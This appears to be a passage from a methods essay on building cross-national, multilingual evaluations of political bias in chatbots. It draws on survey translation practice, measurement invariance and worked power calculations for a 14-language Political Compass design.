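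Even within American politics, the result depends on the grader. Anthropic normally uses Claude to grade the replies, but for its *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* it had GPT-5 regrade the replies to 250 of the prompts. The two graders differed most on Meta's Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair of replies as even-handed when one sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) quotes Anthropic as acknowledging that "there is no agreed-upon definition of political bias".

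Lim and Röttger found that GPT-4o mini's texts on Chinese issues leaned towards criticism in English and towards support in Chinese. OpenAI's scale does not record direction, so it could give both sets of texts similar scores. OpenAI suggests that its method works globally because the same kinds of bias appear in other regions, but that argument does not account for differences in direction.

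## How to build an evaluation that holds across countries

A developer that wants to rank chatbots in English needs a different test from one that wants to know whether French and American users get politically similar answers. An evaluator can build either test in seven steps. Survey researchers follow most of these steps when they study people, and researchers have tried several on language models, though mostly one at a time.

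| Step | Surveys of people | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| State the comparison and the invariance it needs | Standard advice | Proposal |
| Define the construct, then write statements | Established | Tried in English |
| Combine shared and national statements | Established | Proposal |
| Translate in teams and keep several versions | Teams established, but most surveys use one final version | Official and machine versions compared |
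| Cross language with country, vary wording, record refusals | Partly established | Tried in separate studies |
| Add anchors, test invariance, set a margin | Anchors and tests established | Mostly a proposal |
| Check against ordinary use, report by language | Partly established | Tried in part |

### State the comparison

The evaluator first writes down the sentence that the results are supposed to justify, because similar-sounding claims rest on different assumptions.

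| Claim | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Model A is left of model B in French | The statements work the same way for both models |
| The gap between A and B is wider in French than in English | Equal loadings in both languages as well (metric invariance) |
| A is further left in French than in English | Equal loadings and intercepts in both languages (scalar invariance) |
| A is further from the national centre in Poland than in France | Model and parties on one scale in each country, with equal loadings across countries |
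| A supports more left-wing policies for Poland than for France | Equal loadings and intercepts across countries |

A developer that only needs to choose between two models for the French market can skip the translation work entirely.

### Define the construct before choosing statements

*Only a Little to the Left* (Faulborn, Sen and colleagues, 2025) starts from a definition of ideology, whereas most tests of models start from a ready-made questionnaire. Political scientists usually define an ideology as a set of connected and stable ideas, so a model that argues for both sides of an issue has no ideological position to measure. The researchers separated an economic from a cultural dimension and took statements from the joint questionnaire of the European Values Study and the World Values Survey. Two of the researchers labelled each statement as left or right and as economic or cultural,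 with good agreement (kappa of 0.77 and 0.76, where 1 is perfect).

GPT-4 then rewrote every statement twice, once in different words and once to express the opposite view. The researchers treated the Political Compass statements the same way, for a total of 89 statements in three versions each. They asked 11 models about each version in ten ways, three times each, and collected 88,110 answers. Nine of the ten ways of asking allowed a free reply. A classifier trained on 1,320 hand-labelled answers sorted the replies, and the researchers discarded the third of the data on which it was least confident.

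Their score balances left-wing statements against right-wing ones:

$$B = \frac{(a_R - d_R) - (a_L - d_L)}{2}$$

Here $a_R$ and $d_R$ are the shares of right-wing statements that the model agrees and disagrees with, and $a_L$ and $d_L$ are the same shares for left-wing statements. The score runs from -1 (left) to +1 (right). A model that agrees with 80 percent of the statements on each side and disagrees with the other 20 percent scores (0.6 - 0.6) / 2 = 0. This scoring cancels out a general tendency to agree, which the social axis of the Political Compass does not do.

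No model was clearly on the right, and models trained to follow instructions were further left than their untuned versions. The two questionnaires disagreed about some models, most visibly GPT-3.5, which looked more left-wing on the Political Compass. Kendall's tau between the two rankings of the 11 models was 0.60 on the cultural dimension and 0.71 on the economic one. Assuming no ties, the questionnaires ordered 11 of the 55 pairs of models differently on the cultural dimension and 8 on the economic one.

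Faulborn and colleagues recommend the survey items because, unlike the Political Compass, they come with documentation of how researchers developed and tested them. That is a good reason to prefer them, but it doesn't show that they are valid for models. The World Values Survey asks people to choose a point between two opposing views, for example that the government should take more responsibility for providing for everyone or that people should provide for themselves. A model asked to agree or disagree with only one of these views is answering a different question. The relationship between people's answers to the survey's economic and cultural questions also varies by country.

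An evaluator working across countries needs to measure narrower constructs than "economic left-right", such as redistribution and market regulation. If a questionnaire mixes the two, a translation that gives more weight to one can change which of two models ranks further left, even if neither model's positions have changed.

### Combine shared statements with national ones

Survey designers can ask the same questions everywhere, ask different questions that suit each population, or mix the two. *Questionnaire Design* (Harkness, Bilgen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the limits of the first approach with a question about whether the respondent has difficulty walking several blocks, which makes little sense in countries where neighbourhoods are not laid out in blocks. Asking different questions avoids this problem but makes it harder to justify comparing answers item by item.

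Voting advice applications for the 2024 European Parliament election include examples of both fully shared and mixed designs. The European University Institute ran one called EU&I, which put the same 30 statements to users in all 27 member states. *Research helping citizens and citizens helping research* (2025) quotes one of them: "Taxation on the wealthiest part of the population should be increased". The statement is easy to translate, but what agreement implies depends on a country's current taxes.

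VoteMatch Europe's *What is VoteMatch?* describes a mixed design. National partners agreed on 25 common statements. Each partner used at least 15 of them in its own application, choosing those that were relevant in its country and distinguished between its parties, and could add its own statements. The parties answered all 25 common statements, so a user who had answered only 15 could still be matched with parties abroad.

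If a model evaluation copied this design exactly, two countries that each chose 15 of 25 statements might have only five in common, and three countries might have none. The evaluator should therefore fix a core set of statements that every country uses, and let local experts add to it but not remove anything. The evaluator can then use scores on the core to compare countries, and scores on the national statements to measure the model's position in disputes that matter locally.

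Some core statements can also include national facts. Surveys already do this for education by asking a common question with each country's own list of qualifications, which researchers convert to an international standard. For tax, an evaluator could likewise give the country's current top rate and ask whether it should rise by five percentage points. A second statement, the same in every country, could be that the top rate should be at least 50 percent. The first measures the direction of change a model supports and the second measures the level, so the evaluator should not add them up as if they were interchangeable. Nobody appears to have tried this with language models.

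### Translate in teams, and keep more than one version

Cross-national surveys translate by a team procedure known as TRAPD, for translation, review, adjudication, pretesting and documentation:

1. Two translators work independently from the original questionnaire.
2. They compare their versions with a reviewer and discuss each item.
3. An adjudicator makes the final decisions.
4. Members of the target population test the result.
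5. The team records its decisions, difficulties and deviations throughout.

Mohler, Dorer and colleagues (2016), in *Translation*, recommend this in place of back translation, in which a second translator translates the text back into the original language for comparison. Back translation can miss a change in meaning. In an example from Harkness and colleagues, a close French version of "Does he like adventures?" would probably return to English intact, but French readers are likely to think of love affairs.

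The answer options need to be translated as carefully as the statements. Mohler and colleagues cite surveys in four countries in which inconsistent translations of the word "fair" on a self-rated health scale changed the distribution of answers. They also advise translating every version from the original, so that errors in a Spanish questionnaire, for example, don't carry over to a Catalan one.

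Pretesting can reveal misunderstandings that bilingual experts miss. In web probing, respondents to an online survey answer a question and then explain what they had in mind. Leitgöb and colleagues describe a study of 3,695 people in six countries that probed an item on civil disobedience. Canadians and Americans associated the term with violence, while respondents in Denmark, Germany, Hungary and Spain did not. In another study, many Mexicans took a question about pride in their country's social security system to be about crime. Asking a model to explain how it understands a term in each language costs almost nothing, but its explanation may not reflect what determined its answer, so the statements still need to be tested on people.

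The team procedure normally ends with one agreed version. For models, the evaluator should keep at least two, produced by teams that have not seen each other's work, because a single version gives no indication of how much the choice of words matters. If $Y_{l1}$ and $Y_{l2}$ are a model's scores under two translations into language $l$, the variance due to translation is roughly

$$\hat\sigma_T^2 = \frac{1}{2L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}(Y_{l1} - Y_{l2})^2$$

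over $L$ languages, less the part that comes from random variation between runs. The official and machine-translated questionnaires that Levy Yeyati and colleagues gave to five models in Spanish and French allow a first estimate. Economic scores from the two versions typically differed by about 0.6 points. After subtracting the variation between runs, this implies a standard deviation of about 0.4 points between translations. The estimate is rough because it covers only two languages, and one version in each pair came from a machine.

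The evaluator should also publish the translations and keep them unchanged. Mohler and colleagues note that altered translations in later waves of the World Values Survey have made it impossible to analyse trends in some countries. A developer that improves its Persian questionnaire between two generations of a model would face the same problem unless it retested the older model with the new questionnaire.

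### Vary language and country separately

Questions about Spain and Argentina, each asked in Spanish and in English, make four combinations. Suppose a model's economic scores are as follows.

| | Asked in Spanish | Asked in English |
|---|---|---|
| About Spain | -4 | -3 |
| About Argentina | -2 | -3 |

An evaluator who asked only about Spain would conclude that Spanish moves the model one point to the left, while asking only about Argentina would suggest a move of one point to the right. The effect of language here depends on the country and averages to zero. Lim and Röttger's writing test on China and the United States used this kind of design.

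The evaluator also has to vary how the question is asked. In the study by Faulborn and colleagues, an untuned Llama 2 model looked moderately left-wing when the prompt asked for its opinion and strongly right-wing when the prompt asked it to respond to the statement. A well-spread sample of the combinations of wording, option order and answer labels gives good averages, so the evaluator doesn't need to test them all.

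A setting that makes scores steadier can also shift them. When Debevc and colleagues let Qwen models reason before answering in English, the area over which the scores were scattered fell by about half, but the average economic score also moved 0.33 points to the left. Evaluators should therefore report whether a model reasoned first, and should not treat the steadier result as a more precise version of the result without reasoning.

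Evaluators need to record why answers are missing. Levy Yeyati and colleagues had nine missing answers, eight because of limits on the number of requests and one because the reply contained no usable number. If these had been refusals concentrated in one language, that would have been a finding in itself. Evaluators can check how much refusals could change the score by calculating it twice, once counting every refusal as the most left-wing answer and once as the most right-wing.

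If a second model classifies free answers, people need to check its classifications in every language. Debevc and colleagues compared the recorded answers with the stances that models stated explicitly in their English replies. The two matched in 95 percent of the clear cases overall, but in only 75 percent for the smallest Gemma model. Accuracy may vary as much between languages as between models.

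### Add anchors and decide what counts as negligible

Anchors, such as parties that experts have already placed on a left-right scale, help detect a shift that affects every statement. One inexpensive anchor for free-text tests would be a fixed set of replies whose political stance bilingual readers have agreed on. If the grader rates the Persian versions of these replies further right than the English ones, the evaluator knows the error comes from the grader and can estimate its size.

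Few studies include enough models for a factor analysis. With about 100 models, evaluators can test individual statements for differential item functioning. With fewer, they can at least check whether a difference between languages appears across most statements or only a handful. They can also test the questionnaire by surveying people in each country. If the statements don't work alike across countries for people, that is a good reason to revise them, though statements that pass this test may still not work alike for models.

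An equivalence test also needs a margin, the largest difference that would not matter. Leitgöb and colleagues suggest simulations to find out how much non-invariance a conclusion can tolerate, but offer no figure that applies to language models. The evaluator has to set the margin based on the purpose of the test, before seeing the results.

On the Political Compass, moving one answer by one option changes the economic score by about 0.37 points and the social score by about 0.16. A margin of half a point therefore corresponds to one or two of the 18 economic answers, or about three of the 43 social ones, moving one step in the same direction. On either axis, that is roughly one answer in 13. Most users would not notice such a change. The same margin would be too wide for ranking models, since four of the five models that Levy Yeyati and colleagues tested were within 0.63 points of each other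 on economics in English.

### Check ordinary use and report each language

A questionnaire score may be a poor predictor of what users read. Debevc and colleagues assigned political roles to models and then had them detect hate speech in English texts. The roles that had moved questionnaire scores by several points changed the estimated probability of hate speech much less, and no single feature of the prompt dominated the results. An evaluator should therefore also use real users' requests to collect letters, summaries and explanations in each language, and check whether they differ in the direction that the questionnaire scores predict. If they don't, the evaluator should not present the questionnaire result as a description of the chatbot's everyday behaviour.

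Levy Yeyati and colleagues advise reporting the model's position in each language separately, along with the differences between languages and the version of the questionnaire. A pooled score may not match what users see in any language. For example, GPT-3.5's economic scores in English, Spanish and French average -3.35, which is more than two points away from both the English and the French score. Adding another language would also change the average.

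An evaluation should also report the distribution of answers. *Bias Beyond Borders* shows the share of each kind of stance in every language alongside the average, so readers can tell whether the model mostly gives mild answers in a language or gives strong answers in opposite directions that cancel out in the average.

### What 52,080 calls can detect

Suppose an evaluator puts the 62 statements of the Political Compass to a model in 14 languages, with three independent translations and 20 versions of the prompt:

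$$62 \times 14 \times 3 \times 20 = 52{,}080 \text{ calls per model}$$

The English test uses three independently worded versions instead of translations. The whole test makes about 52,000 calls per model, which is 70 times as many as Levy Yeyati and colleagues planned but less than a sixth of the 334,800 statement-level evaluations that Debevc and colleagues ran per model. If each call uses 200 tokens, the total is about 10.4 million tokens, which would cost $52 at an assumed price of $5 per million. Free-text answers would cost several times more, and grading them would add to that cost.

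The standard error of the difference between two languages is approximately

$$SE = \sqrt{2\left(\frac{\sigma_T^2}{3} + \frac{\sigma_P^2}{20} + \frac{\sigma_R^2}{60}\right)}$$

where $\sigma_T$ is the standard deviation between translations, $\sigma_P$ describes how differently the two languages react to a change of prompt, and $\sigma_R$ is the variation between runs. The data of Levy Yeyati and colleagues suggest about 0.4 for $\sigma_T$ and 0.45 for $\sigma_R$ on the economic axis. With an assumed value of 0.5 for $\sigma_P$, the standard error is 0.37 points.

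The design would detect a true one-point difference nearly 80 percent of the time, but a true half-point difference only about 27 percent. It could not establish equivalence within half a point even if the two scores were identical, because the 90 percent interval would extend 0.61 points in each direction. With a margin of one point, it could establish equivalence if the scores differed by less than 0.39 points.

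Adding translations would reduce the standard error more than adding prompts. Doubling the translations from three to six per language would lower it from 0.37 to 0.29, while doubling the prompts from 20 to 40 would lower it only to 0.35 for the same number of calls. Translation is the weakest part of the design because each language has only three versions, no matter how many times the model answers them.

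With 14 languages, there are 91 pairs to compare. Even if no languages differed, about four or five pairs would look significant at the 5 percent level. The evaluator should name the comparisons of interest in advance or apply a stricter threshold.

This design cannot answer some questions, however many calls it uses. It includes no national context, so it cannot separate the effect of the Spanish language from the effect of Spain as a setting. It cannot detect a bias shared by all three translations, such as one caused by a political term with no neutral equivalent in the language. It also cannot show whether a remaining difference reflects the model's position or the way the statements work in that language. Because it contains no ordinary conversations, it cannot measure bias in them. Adding two national contexts would address the first problem but double the number of calls to 104,160.

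### Objections

Full comparability may be unattainable, since even surveys of people rarely achieve it across many countries. But an evaluator only needs errors small enough for the claim being made. Three well-made translations could support the claim that a model is three points further right in French than in English, even though they could not support a ranking of 14 languages. Comparability is harder to achieve on cultural issues, because different disputes divide the parties in different countries. Where countries share no common dimension, better translation cannot create one, and the evaluator should report only national results.

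The procedure may also cost too much because expert labour, unlike computing, is expensive. EU&I needed 152 experts in 27 country teams to select and place parties and translate the materials into 25 languages. Mohler and colleagues call translation inexpensive relative to a whole survey, but a survey's cost includes interviewing people, which a test of models does not require. The design with three translations requires 2,418 translated statements across 13 languages, plus the review meetings and pretests.

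Much of this work is reusable, however. One set of translations can be used for every model, and the EUI makes its data on party positions available to researchers. But models may have seen public statements, and the parties' answers to them, in training. An evaluator with little money can test four languages properly instead of testing 14 with a single machine translation each.

The most serious alternative is to abandon the common scale and evaluate models separately in each country. *Large Means Left* (2025), for example, compared models with the Bundestag parties on statements from the Wahl-O-Mat, Germany's best-known voting advice application. Local experts can choose the disputes that matter, and a German reader knows what it means for a chatbot to agree most with a particular party. For a voter or developer interested in one country, this is the better test, and it should come first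 if there is money for only one test.

Separate evaluations cannot, however, show whether a company serves its language groups differently, because equal distances from two national centres can result from different policies. Levy Yeyati and colleagues note that users cannot see the answers that speakers of other languages receive, so they cannot object to a difference. Outsiders can find such differences only through comparable measurements. National questionnaires that share a fixed core of questions can support both national evaluation and comparison across languages, but the core must be long enough that one loose translation does not determine the result.
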